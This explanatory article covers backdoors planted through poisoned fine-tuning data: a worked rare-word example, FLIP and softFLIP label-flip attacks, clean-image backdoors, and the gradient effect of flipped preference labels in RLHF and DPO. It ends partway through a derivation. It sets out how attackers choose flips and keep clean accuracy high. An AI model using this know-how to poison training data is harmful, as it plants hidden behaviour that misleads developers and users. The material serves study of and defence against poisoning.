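# Trojans in pretrained models from flipped labels and poisoned fine-tuning data

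## Pretrained models, training labels and backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally. One way to implant a backdoor is to corrupt some of the model's training data.

Most language models, and many image models, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on a very large general dataset. A language model, for example, learns to predict text from huge amounts of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, someone trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset so that it does a particular job. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) explain in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that most practitioners can't afford pretraining, so they download a pretrained model and only fine-tune it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning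 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts as fine-tuning both updates to all of a model's parameters and updates to a small add-on set (an adapter), and it includes training on human preferences as well as on example answers.

### What serves as a label

Pretraining mostly does without labels. Fine-tuning usually depends on them, and a "label" can be any of these:

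| Label | A training example | Corrupting only the label |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A film review marked "negative" | Marking the same review "positive" |
| Written answer | A question with a good answer to it | Putting a different answer under the same question |
| Preference label | A prompt, two responses, and an annotator's choice of the better one | Swapping the choice |

Developers use class labels to train classifiers such as spam filters, and written answers for instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests. They commonly use preference labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, and then tune the language model towards high scores. The three kinds of label give an attacker very different amounts of control. A written answer can contain any text, so a single one can spell out the behaviour the attacker wants, whereas a preference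 label carries one bit and limits the attacker to the two responses provided.

### Flipping a label and injecting an example

Label flipping changes the label of an existing training example and leaves its input untouched. Injection adds a new example or alters the input of an existing one. In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker does both, putting a trigger into some inputs and giving them the label that the trigger should later produce. Someone inspecting the dataset can find an injected trigger in the inputs, but after label flipping alone, every input is genuine and the only evidence is a label that doesn't fit.

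Other attackers control inputs but not labels. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. The attacker then needs clean-label poison, which is poisoned examples with correct labels. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors.

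Pretrained models make one form of clean-label attack easier. A model represents each input internally as a vector in its feature space. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe attacks that change an image too slightly for a person to notice but move its vector close to that of a target image. Fine-tuning on the altered image with its correct label then makes the model misclassify the target. The attacker needs to know roughly how the victim's model represents images, which is not hard when the victim starts from a standard public model.

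### What the attacker wants

Poisoning can serve quite different ends, and only some of them involve a trigger. NIST separates them by their effect on the finished model.

Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. Early attacks on spam filters did this by putting many words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter learned as spam, until it began to block legitimate mail. Flipping labels at random can also lower overall performance, though the attacker may have to flip a large share of the dataset. The victim can usually notice the attack because the model scores worse on ordinary performance measures.

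Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as one particular person's photograph. The attacker doesn't need to add anything to the photograph later. Targeted poisoning is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, because a few mislabeled examples are enough, so most research on it assumes clean labels.

A backdoor changes the model's output on any input that carries the trigger. It therefore requires the attacker to poison the training data and somebody to present the trigger to the finished model later. The attacker can reuse the backdoor on inputs that did not exist when they poisoned the data, such as a new film review that they want the model to classify as positive.

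Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's refusals, or make it refuse too much, without a trigger. Li and colleagues call this "safety alignment drift". It can look like a backdoor, but it shows up in ordinary testing, which may miss a backdoor.

### Who can touch the data

Very few organisations write and label all of their own fine-tuning data. The people and systems with some access to it include:

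- **Crowd workers and contractors.** Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, point out that anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk annotated ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 14 million images. Honest workers make plenty of mistakes too, so a colluding group could hide its wrong labels among theirs.
- **Data vendors.** Firms that sell datasets or labelling services can change inputs and labels alike, and so can anyone who gets a job there.
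- **Users.** A user who rates a chatbot's reply supplies something close to a preference label, and also wrote the prompt.
- **Authors of public datasets.** They control everything in the file that other people download.
- **Teacher models.** In knowledge distillation, one model's outputs serve as the labels for another. Whoever controls the teacher controls the labels, even if the student's owner collected every input personally.

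All of these routes exist at a leading developer. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, private datasets from third parties, preference data, and synthetic data from other models. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow their use. For an earlier generation of models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company listing data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources. Neither document breaks these sources down by stage of training or gives evidence of poisoning.

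It is less clear how hard it would be to use this access. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) say that an attacker could potentially infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the public web. Practitioners do seem worried. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2020 industry survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

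An attacker might also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly and publishing the result, or by distributing a tampered adapter. But Li and colleagues find that researchers studying fine-tuning most often assume the attacker controls some of the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative is fine-tuned on 10,000 reviews, half of each kind. An attacker picks 100 of the negative reviews, inserts a rare word that occurs nowhere else in the set, and labels them positive. The poison count (the number of poisoned examples) is then 100, and the poisoning rate (their share of the training set) is 1%.

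Suppose that the classifier gives every word a weight, adds the weights up into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability that the review is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A real language model is far more complicated, but this simple version shows the mechanism. Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss small. The loss on one review is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gives to that review's label. The loss is therefore close to zero when the model confidently predicts the label, and large when it confidently predicts a different one.

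Suppose the model has learned the ordinary words of praise and complaint, and scores positive reviews at +3 and negative ones at −3. Each of the 9,900 clean reviews then has a loss of about 0.049, or 481 in total. The 100 poisoned reviews are labeled "positive", but they score −3 because their text is negative and the rare word has a weight of zero. Each has a loss of about 3.05, or 305 in total. The poisoned reviews are therefore 1% of the data but account for 39% of the loss.

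Training could reduce the loss of 305 on the poisoned reviews by changing the weights of ordinary words. If this moved the scores of all negative reviews from −3 to −2, the loss on the poisoned reviews would fall by 92, but the loss on the 4,900 clean negative reviews would rise by 384, for a net increase of 292. Raising the weight of the rare word from 0 to 6 instead moves the poisoned reviews to +3 and cuts their loss from 305 to about 5. It changes no other score in the dataset, because no other review contains the word.

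The slope of the total loss with respect to the rare word's weight is the sum of (p − 1) over the reviews that contain the word. Since p is always below 1, every term is negative, so no review lowers the weight, and every training step that includes a poisoned review raises it.

Now test the finished classifier. A review without the rare word gets exactly the score it would have had anyway, so accuracy on ordinary reviews does not move. A typical negative review with the word goes from −3 to +3 and comes out positive. (A really savage one that started at −8 only gets to −2 and stays negative, so the backdoor is not perfect at this weight.)

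The attack works largely because the word is rare. If it also appeared in 500 clean negative reviews, training on those would lower its weight again. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words for this reason, and because a common word would trigger the backdoor on unrelated inputs and reveal it. The attack also needs the mislabelled reviews to share a cue. If the attacker had mislabelled the same 100 reviews without inserting the word, no single weight could have fit all the wrong labels, and the result would probably have been a slightly noisier classifier with no backdoor.

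A neural network can learn something close to a separate weight for each trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) implanted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits and found that some of its first-layer filters had become dedicated to recognising the trigger. In a traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but groups of neurons near the output fired only when the trigger was present. The backdoor is not always as separate from ordinary behaviour as in the arithmetic above. In the digit network, errors on clean images rose as the share of triggered images in the training set grew.

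### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. For a classifier f, a function T that adds the trigger, and n test inputs whose true class is not the target, it is

ASR = (number of inputs x with f(T(x)) = target class) / n

The attack success rate for a backdoor must exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, since a correct answer on them would look like a success for the attacker. Papers on targeted poisoning use the same term for a different measure. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned data, counts an attack without a trigger as successful if it changes the prediction on a single chosen sample, over 20 trials, but measures backdoor success over the whole triggered test set.

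Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Studies need to report it alongside attack success rate, because a model that always gives the target answer has a perfect attack success rate but is useless. The spam experiments of Kurita and colleagues came close to this. Their simplest attack got 97.1% of triggered spam past the filter, but the filter's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from 99.0 to 41.0, too low for anyone to keep using it. For models that write text, Souly and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of responses to trigger-free prompts in which the implanted behaviour does not appear, which doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

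They also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different cue on which the model behaves normally. A high value means that the backdoor is precise. Precision helps the attacker, since a backdoor that also responds to similar cues will eventually activate for an ordinary user. It also makes the backdoor harder to detect by testing, because the tester must find the trigger almost exactly.

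Even a clean model makes some of the mistakes an attacker wants, so attack success rates do not start from zero. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, call this baseline the clean-label floor and measured it by training an image classifier with only correct labels. With the trigger added, the classifier labelled 6.1% of dog pictures as cats but only 0.1% of truck pictures as deer. An attack success rate of 6% after a defence would therefore mean the defence had fully succeeded for dogs and cats, but it would be sixty times the floor for trucks and deer.

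Clean text classifiers also misclassify some inputs that contain a trigger. In tests by Kurita and colleagues, clean models labeled 4.2% of triggered negative sentences as positive, 7.3% of triggered toxic posts as harmless, and 0.4% of triggered spam as legitimate. One of their more elaborate attacks also scored 0.4% on spam, so it had no effect.

The trigger can make images harder to classify, which raises the attack's baseline success rate, measured on a network with no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on traffic signs, the accuracy of such a network dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. If any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, the baseline for that attack is 18%.

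### Early history

Poisoning is older than deep learning. According to NIST, the first known case was a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *BadLabel* (2023) traces label flipping to a 2010 study in which attackers labeled harmless emails "spam". *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) examined how label manipulation affects support vector machines, which were standard classifiers at the time. These attacks had no trigger. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, in 2017. Their digit classifier made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than one trained on clean data, and it output the attacker's chosen label on at least 99.9% of triggered images in the single-target tests. Validation on clean images would not have caught it. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues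 put backdoors into the weights of pretrained language models, and many of them still worked after a user had fine-tuned the model. Label flipping and backdoors remained largely separate subjects because a backdoor seemed to require a trigger in the training inputs. In 2023 Jha and colleagues showed that carefully chosen label flips could be enough to plant a backdoor.

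## Backdoors made by changing class labels alone

In the film-review example, the rare word became a trigger because it appeared in the mislabelled reviews. An attacker who controls only the labels can't put a trigger into the training data. Jha and colleagues get round this in image classifiers with FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison"), a method that uses a trigger no training image contains.

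### How clean images can teach a trigger

A simple image classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose it separates deer from trucks by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. The score is s = w·x, where x is the image and w is the list of weights. A positive score means "deer". The trigger is a pattern δ that the attacker adds to an image at test time. This changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker wants w·δ to be large.

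A training step on an image labelled "deer" adds a small multiple of that image to the weights:

w ← w + η(1 − p)x

Here p is the probability the classifier currently gives to "deer", and η is the step size. The step therefore changes w·δ by η(1 − p)(x·δ). This helps the attacker if x·δ is above zero, meaning that the image x overlaps at least slightly with the trigger. Many ordinary photographs do so by chance, without containing the trigger.

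The overlap is weak, though. Suppose δ·δ = 1 and a clean truck picture has an overlap of 0.1. Stamping the trigger on a picture adds 1 to its overlap, so the attacker needs ten relabelled clean pictures to match the push from one stamped trigger. Each relabelled picture also adds everything else it shows to the "deer" weights, including whatever makes a truck look like a truck, which lowers clean accuracy. Ideally the attacker would find a set of pictures whose overlaps with the trigger add up while the rest of their content mostly cancels out. This is harder in a neural network, which works on learned features rather than raw pixels.

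### Relabelling at random

Jha and colleagues first tried two simple ways of choosing which labels to change. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. The attacker wanted the model to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the picture. One method relabelled random trucks as deer, and the other relabelled the trucks with the largest pixel overlap with the trigger (x·δ above).

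Neither random choice nor choice by overlap worked well. With 1,000 flips, their attack success rates were 16.2% and 17.9%. With 2,500 flips, the rates rose to 42.9% and 51.3%, still below the 54.9% that FLIP reached with 300. Jha and colleagues describe the gap as an order of magnitude.

Even that comparison is too kind to the simple methods. Trucks are a tenth of the test pictures, so if all the lost clean accuracy falls on trucks, each point lost means that the network now gets another 10% of clean trucks wrong. Here is that estimate for random relabelling, next to the measured attack success:

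| Trucks relabelled | Share of all trucks | Clean trucks lost (estimate) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 7% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 14% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 30% | 23% | 23.0% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 47% | 42.9% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 94% | 94.9% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. It looks as if the network misclassifies a growing share of trucks as deer, with or without the trigger. At 5,000 flips the attacker has relabelled every truck in the dataset, so "95% attack success" means only that the network was never trained on a correctly labelled truck. Random flipping breaks the truck class and probably doesn't create a backdoor.

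### How FLIP chooses the labels

What the attacker would really like to solve is a problem with two levels. Write y for a complete list of labels, X for the training images and θ_y for the parameters of a network trained on X with those labels:

maximise over y: ASR(θ_y) + λ · CA(θ_y)

where θ_y minimises the training loss L(f(X; θ), y)

ASR is the attack success rate, CA is clean accuracy, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to clean accuracy. The outer problem is to choose the labels, and the inner problem is to train a network on them.

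Solving directly for the labels that best plant a backdoor is impractical. The attacker would have to fully train a network to test each list of labels, and there are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten classes to 50,000 pictures. Improving the labels gradually would require tracing each label's effect through every training step, which takes far too much computation. Both approaches also assume that the attacker knows the victim's network and training images.

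FLIP replaces the two-level problem with imitation. The attacker first trains an "expert", a network with an ordinary backdoor, on pictures that contain the trigger, and records how its parameters change during training. The attacker then looks for labels that make clean pictures change a network's parameters in the same way. The victim never receives the expert.

Let θ_k be the expert's parameters at some point in its training. The expert's next step, on a batch that includes triggered pictures, takes it to θ_(k+1). The attacker goes back to θ_k and takes a different step, using the same pictures without triggers and with labels that can be adjusted. This leads to φ_(k+1). FLIP adjusts the labels to reduce the normalised distance between the two results:

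D = ‖θ_(k+1) − φ_(k+1)‖² / ‖θ_(k+1) − θ_k‖²

D is 0 if the new labels reproduce the expert's step exactly, and 1 if they don't move the parameters at all. Early training steps are much larger than later ones, and dividing by the length of the expert's step keeps the early ones from dominating. The attacker now has to trace a label's effect through only one training step. Jha and colleagues estimate that a whole attack could take less than one hour on a graphics processor.

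If D were zero at every step, a network trained on clean pictures with these labels would end up identical to the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, so the victim's network drifts away from the expert.

While FLIP adjusts them, the labels are soft: each picture has a number (a logit) for every class instead of one definite class. An annotator has to submit a definite class, so the attacker ranks the pictures by

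score = (largest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the correct class)

and flips the labels of the m highest-scoring pictures, each to its highest-scoring wrong class. A larger m gives a stronger attack and a less accurate model.

Of the 1,500 flips Dey and Islam counted, 1,297 were on truck pictures and 1,209 changed the label to "deer", although this score includes no rule for choosing either class. About a quarter of all trucks then have a wrong label, even though the poisoning rate for the whole dataset is only 3%.

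Two results suggest that the flips imitate a trigger's effect on a network's learned features rather than its appearance. Choosing pictures by pixel overlap was little better than chance, as described above. When Jha and colleagues used an untrained expert with random weights, 1,500 flips gave only 22.4% attack success, about the same as random relabelling. Training the expert for a single pass raised that to 86.8%. They also found that the gradient (the direction of the parameter update) from relabelled clean pictures at first resembled the gradient from clean data, then abruptly switched to resembling the one from triggered data.

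### Results on CIFAR-10

Each cell below shows the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over ten trained networks. The attacker knew the victim's network type and training images. ResNet-32 is a small network, while ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are much larger.

| Network and trigger | 0 flips | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, wave pattern | 0.1 / 92.4 | 54.9 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 91.7 | 99.4 / 90.7 | 99.8 / 89.9 |
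| ResNet-32, four corner patches | 0.0 / 92.5 | 95.3 / 92.0 | 99.6 / 91.6 | 99.5 / 90.8 | 99.9 / 89.9 |
| ResNet-32, three pixels | 0.0 / 92.6 | 6.0 / 91.7 | 10.8 / 91.2 | 21.2 / 90.0 | 29.9 / 88.9 |
| ResNet-18, wave pattern | 0.3 / 94.1 | 32.2 / 93.9 | 49.0 / 93.6 | 81.2 / 92.7 | 82.4 / 92.2 |
| VGG-19, wave pattern | 0.0 / 93.0 | 9.2 / 92.5 | 21.4 / 92.2 | 48.0 / 91.1 | 69.5 / 90.4 |

The main result is a 99.4% success rate for the wave pattern with 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Jha and colleagues report that this lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, though the averages in the table give 1.7. The corner patches are more striking because 300 flips, or 0.6% of the labels, gave 95.3% success and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Random relabelling with a similar loss of accuracy has a far lower success rate, so the trigger clearly matters here.

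With the three-pixel trigger, flipping 1,500 labels lowered the network's clean accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. If those added errors were all on trucks, they would account for over a third of the truck images. The 29.9% attack success rate could therefore consist entirely of ordinary mistakes about trucks. Jha and colleagues say only that this trigger is hard to plant through labels. A plausible reason is that hardly anything in natural photographs resembles three isolated pixels of particular colours, so the attacker has no clean images that would teach a network to respond to the trigger.

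VGG-19 was also harder to attack, with 69.5% success at 1,500 flips. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, success stayed between 50% and 60% from 500 flips onwards. Each class has only 500 images, so the attacker may have run out of useful ones. Overall clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its starting value, but it would drop by only half a point even if the network failed on one class entirely. FLIP worked better on CIFAR-100, reaching 95.2% success at 1,500 flips.

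Overall accuracy doesn't show all the damage on CIFAR-10 either. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured each class separately and found that FLIP reduced accuracy by 1.7 points on average but by as much as 13.3 points in a class that the attacker wanted misclassified. A developer could miss the larger drop by checking only the average, but would have a fair chance of noticing it by checking each class on test labels that the attacker did not supply.

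### The 2026 reproduction

In October 2026, Dey and Islam published a partial reproduction using CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 and 1,500 flipped labels. Their attack with the wave pattern succeeded 99.7% of the time over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%, and their clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original.

For this test they used the truck-to-deer labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so it confirms that those labels work but not that someone else can design new ones. They then ran the whole method on three other pairs of classes. The attack made the model classify cars as trucks 99.4% of the time, dogs as cats 94.7% and cats as dogs 94.4%. The clean-label baseline explains only about 6 points of the dog-to-cat rate.

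The patch trigger gave 32.4% in a single run, against the published 99.9%, while clean accuracy nearly matched (89.94% against 89.91%). But Dey and Islam put a patch in only one corner of the picture, which is a much weaker trigger than the four corner patches Jha and colleagues used. The low figure therefore neither refutes nor confirms the original result, and Dey and Islam draw no conclusions about defences from it. So far, then, the reproduction covers one trigger on one dataset, with small networks trained from scratch.

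### What the attacker has to know

An annotator usually doesn't know which network the customer will train, and may see only some of the data. Jha and colleagues tested the attack under both limits.

FLIP is much less effective when the attacker has limited access to the training data. With 1,500 flips, its success rate was 98.5% when the attacker could see 80% of the training pictures, 74.1% when they saw 40%, and 21.8% when they saw 20%, which is no better than random relabelling. A single crowd worker with a few thousand pictures therefore probably can't use FLIP, but a labelling company or a large group of colluding workers could.

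There is more disagreement about how much the choice of network matters. Labels that Jha and colleagues designed on a ResNet-32 gave 98.0% attack success on a ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels designed on a ResNet-18 itself. On VGG-19, the ResNet-32 labels gave 63.0%. They conclude that the flips depend mainly on the data and the trigger. Xu and colleagues conclude instead that FLIP works only when the attacker's network resembles the victim's. They also report that FLIP and similar attacks typically lower clean accuracy by over 8 points in order to pass 50% success, averaged over six datasets.

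Part of the difference comes from the task. Xu and colleagues wanted the model to classify pictures from every class as the target class, whereas Jha and colleagues mostly attacked only pictures of trucks. When Jha and colleagues widened the attack to every class, its success rate with 500 flipped labels fell from 87.2% to 58.1%. Xu and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack, so they had less reason than FLIP's inventors to make FLIP work as well as possible. Still, two ResNets are fairly similar, so good transfer between them is weak evidence about transfer between less similar models.

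### Soft labels from a teacher

Researchers had considered knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, as a defence against backdoors. Jha and colleagues gave a teacher an ordinary backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time, then trained a student on clean images labelled with the teacher's outputs. The student's clean accuracy was 94.4%, and the backdoor worked on it 0.2% of the time.

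The backdoor changes the teacher's answers only on pictures that contain the trigger. The student's training pictures don't contain it, so the teacher gives ordinary answers on them and the student learns nothing about the backdoor.

An attacker can get round this by optimising the teacher's answers. A distillation label is a list of numbers, one per class, so the attacker can skip FLIP's last step and supply the soft labels as they are, which Jha and colleagues call softFLIP. It reached 100% attack success on a ResNet-32 with the wave pattern (90.0% clean accuracy) and 98.7% on a ResNet-18 (93.0% clean accuracy). The three-pixel trigger again did badly, with 44.5% attack success.

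The attacker can also blend the corrupted labels with the true ones to reduce the damage to clean accuracy. With a weight of 0.8 on the true labels, the attack on the ResNet-32 still had 99.0% success, and clean accuracy rose to 91.0%. At a weight of 0.9, success fell to 25.3%. Soft labels carry more information than single-class labels, and they worked better on the ResNet-18. At a weight of 0.8, they gave 86.1% success, compared with 57.3% after Jha and colleagues rounded them to single classes.

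These experiments trained the student directly on the optimised labels. An attacker who publishes a teacher for others to download must also make that network produce such labels on whatever pictures the user has. An attacker who runs the teacher as a paid service or sells ready-made soft labels doesn't have this problem.

### Triggers already present in the data

FLIP lets the attacker choose almost any trigger and then search for labels to fit it. Other researchers have started from a feature that some training pictures already have, which removes the puzzle of how a model can learn a trigger that is missing from its training data.

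*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a label-only attack on multi-label models, which list everything they recognise in a picture. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a dog, a bicycle and a bench appearing together (a made-up example). The attacker finds the training pictures that contain the combination and edits their labels to remove an object, add one that isn't there, or swap one for another. The trained model then makes the same mistake whenever the combination appears.

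Chen and colleagues tested the removal version on three image collections and two types of model, with poisoning rates of 1.5% or 5%. The attack succeeded 85.0% to 96.1% of the time, while the models' mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for this task, fell by at most 1.5 points. Clean models also missed the object in 9% to 37% of pictures containing the trigger, so the success rates count only pictures that the clean model got right.

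Shorter combinations worked better because longer ones have more partial matches in the training data. If the combination is a dog, a bicycle and a bench, a picture with a dog and a bicycle but no bench keeps its correct labels, so training on it works against the backdoor.

The method also worked on text. On a collection of newswire stories with 103 topic labels, Chen and colleagues made a classifier omit a topic with 91.6% success at a 5% poisoning rate. The trigger consisted of nested topics, so in effect the classifier learned to omit a broad topic from one narrow type of story. This is closer to a consistent labelling error than to a secret signal an attacker can add to any text.

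A natural trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because it appears in ordinary inputs. If 5% of the training pictures contain the combination, roughly 5% of users' pictures will too, and the model will get them wrong even when nobody is attacking it. Xu and colleagues credit this point to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* by Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024). When Xu and colleagues ran the attack of Chen and colleagues, average precision in the affected class was about 73% to 75%, compared with over 93% under their own method.

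That method trains a generative network to find a feature, such as background colour, that occurs naturally in some pictures of every class, is easy to recognise, and has little to do with the class itself. The attacker relabels the pictures in which the feature is strongest, and later uses the same network to add the feature to any picture. On CIFAR-10 this gave 98.5% attack success with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 50 pictures. An attacker who saw only a tenth of CIFAR-10 still got 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP.

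The extended version of the paper includes a short proof of when such an attack must succeed:

ASR ≥ 1 − e − d

Here e is the model's failure rate on pictures like the relabelled ones, meaning the share it does not assign to the target class. The other term, d, is the total variation distance between those pictures and the triggered test pictures, which is the largest possible difference between the shares of the two groups that fall into any one category. One such category is the pictures that the model assigns to the target class. It contains a share 1 − e of the pictures like the relabelled ones, so it must contain at least 1 − e − d of the triggered pictures. With e = 3% and d = 5%, the attack succeeds on at least 92% of triggered pictures.

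The bound explains why natural features make good triggers, since they let the attacker keep d small. FLIP works even though the bound gives no useful guarantee for it. A photograph covered in FLIP's artificial wave pattern doesn't resemble any relabelled photograph, so d is close to 1. A close resemblance between relabelled and triggered pictures is therefore sufficient for a label-only backdoor, but not necessary.

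### Pretrained models

Most of the networks above started from random weights. For fine-tuning, the most relevant test of FLIP is one that Jha and colleagues ran on a vision transformer, a large image model, which had been pretrained on ImageNet. They froze all of it except the last layer and trained that layer on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. They had designed the flips on much smaller or older networks trained from scratch. The table gives attack success:

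| Flips designed on | 150 flips | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 14.5% | 31.1% | 40.2% |
| VGG-19 | 1.4% | 6.9% | 16.7% | 30.2% | 30.7% |

Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% at 150 flips to about 94% at 1,500. Even if trucks account for that whole loss, ordinary mistakes explain well under half of the successes, so most of the effect seems to come from the trigger.

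Training only the last layer is like training the simple classifier from the start of this section, but on pretrained features instead of pixels. The features can't change, so the network can't learn a new one that detects the trigger. The flipped labels can only make the last layer respond to whatever change the trigger already causes in the features. This could be why 1,500 flips gave 40% here but nearly 100% on a ResNet-32.

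But the cause could also be that the attacker designed the flips on the wrong network. The experiment did not include flips designed on the transformer itself, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. In a real fine-tuning project, an attacker could often design flips on the same model the victim uses if the victim starts from a public one, so 40% is not necessarily a ceiling.

Xu and colleagues got a much lower figure, 3.4% attack success, when they used FLIP to design flips on a ResNet and tested them on a vision transformer at the same 3% poisoning rate. The transformer's 95.2% clean accuracy suggests that it, too, was pretrained. They were attacking every class at once, which is harder, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their own method gave 100% on the same type of transformer with a third as many flips, so the transformer's resistance to FLIP wasn't a general resistance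 to wrong labels.

One of the two models that Chen and colleagues attacked also started from a pretrained network. On the largest image dataset, that model's backdoor worked on 89.1% of triggered images, and the model learned it as early in training as its normal abilities. Pretraining therefore gives little protection when the trigger is something the model can already recognise, such as a combination of familiar objects. It may give more protection against an arbitrary pattern, but the evidence for that is two experiments with mismatched networks.

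None of these studies fine-tuned a pretrained language model on flipped class labels. Chen and colleagues used an older type of network for their text classifier, and the work on flipped labels in language models concerns preference labels.

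## Flipped choices in human preference data

An attacker who controls only preference labels has to find existing pairs whose reversed choices add up to the behaviour they want.

### How a preference label trains a model

Developers use preference labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on the labels, then use it to train the language model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on the labels.

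Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a quality score r(x, y). The probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is then

P(a beats b) = e^r(x,a) / (e^r(x,a) + e^r(x,b)) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same function that turned the film-review score into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters.

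In RLHF, the reward model estimates r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. For each pair, training reduces the loss −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. If y_w scores 2 points higher, the annotator's choice has a predicted probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If someone reverses the label, the loss rises to 2.13, and training pushes the score of the annotator's choice down relative to the other response.

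The developer then has the language model write its own responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the language model with parameters θ, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Developers usually carry out this step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A flipped label affects the language model indirectly, through a reward model that scores responses no annotator has seen.

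DPO uses the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it disappears from the gap between their scores. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, summed over all pairs in the dataset:

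L(θ) = −Σ ln σ( β ln [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with where the reference model had them. Under DPO, a flipped label acts on the language model itself.

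### What one flip does to the gradient

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a single flip for a simplified kind of model called a log-linear policy. This model describes each prompt and response by a fixed list of features ψ(x, y), a vector of length at most 1, and learns only a list of weights θ:

π_θ(y|x) = e^(ψ(x,y)·θ) / (sum of the same expression over all possible responses)

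Write v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) for the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The denominators cancel in the DPO loss, which for one pair becomes −ln σ(z), with z = β v·(θ − θ_ref), where θ_ref holds the reference model's weights. Its gradient is

−β (1 − σ(z)) v

Flipping the label swaps winner and loser, so v becomes −v and z becomes −z. The gradient is now

+β σ(z) v

Subtracting the old gradient from the new one leaves

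β σ(z) v + β (1 − σ(z)) v = β v

Flipping a label changes its contribution to the gradient by βv, regardless of the current weights θ. If the model already gives the correct choice a probability of 90%, the correct label contributes −0.1βv and the flipped label +0.9βv. At 50%, the contributions are −0.5βv and +0.5βv. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts.

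### How many flips an attacker needs

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, summed over all pairs. Training settles at θ† only if the gradient there is zero, so the βv vectors of the flipped pairs must add up to −g†. No feature vector is longer than 1, so v is at most 2 long, and one flip contributes at most 2β. This gives a lower bound:

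number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

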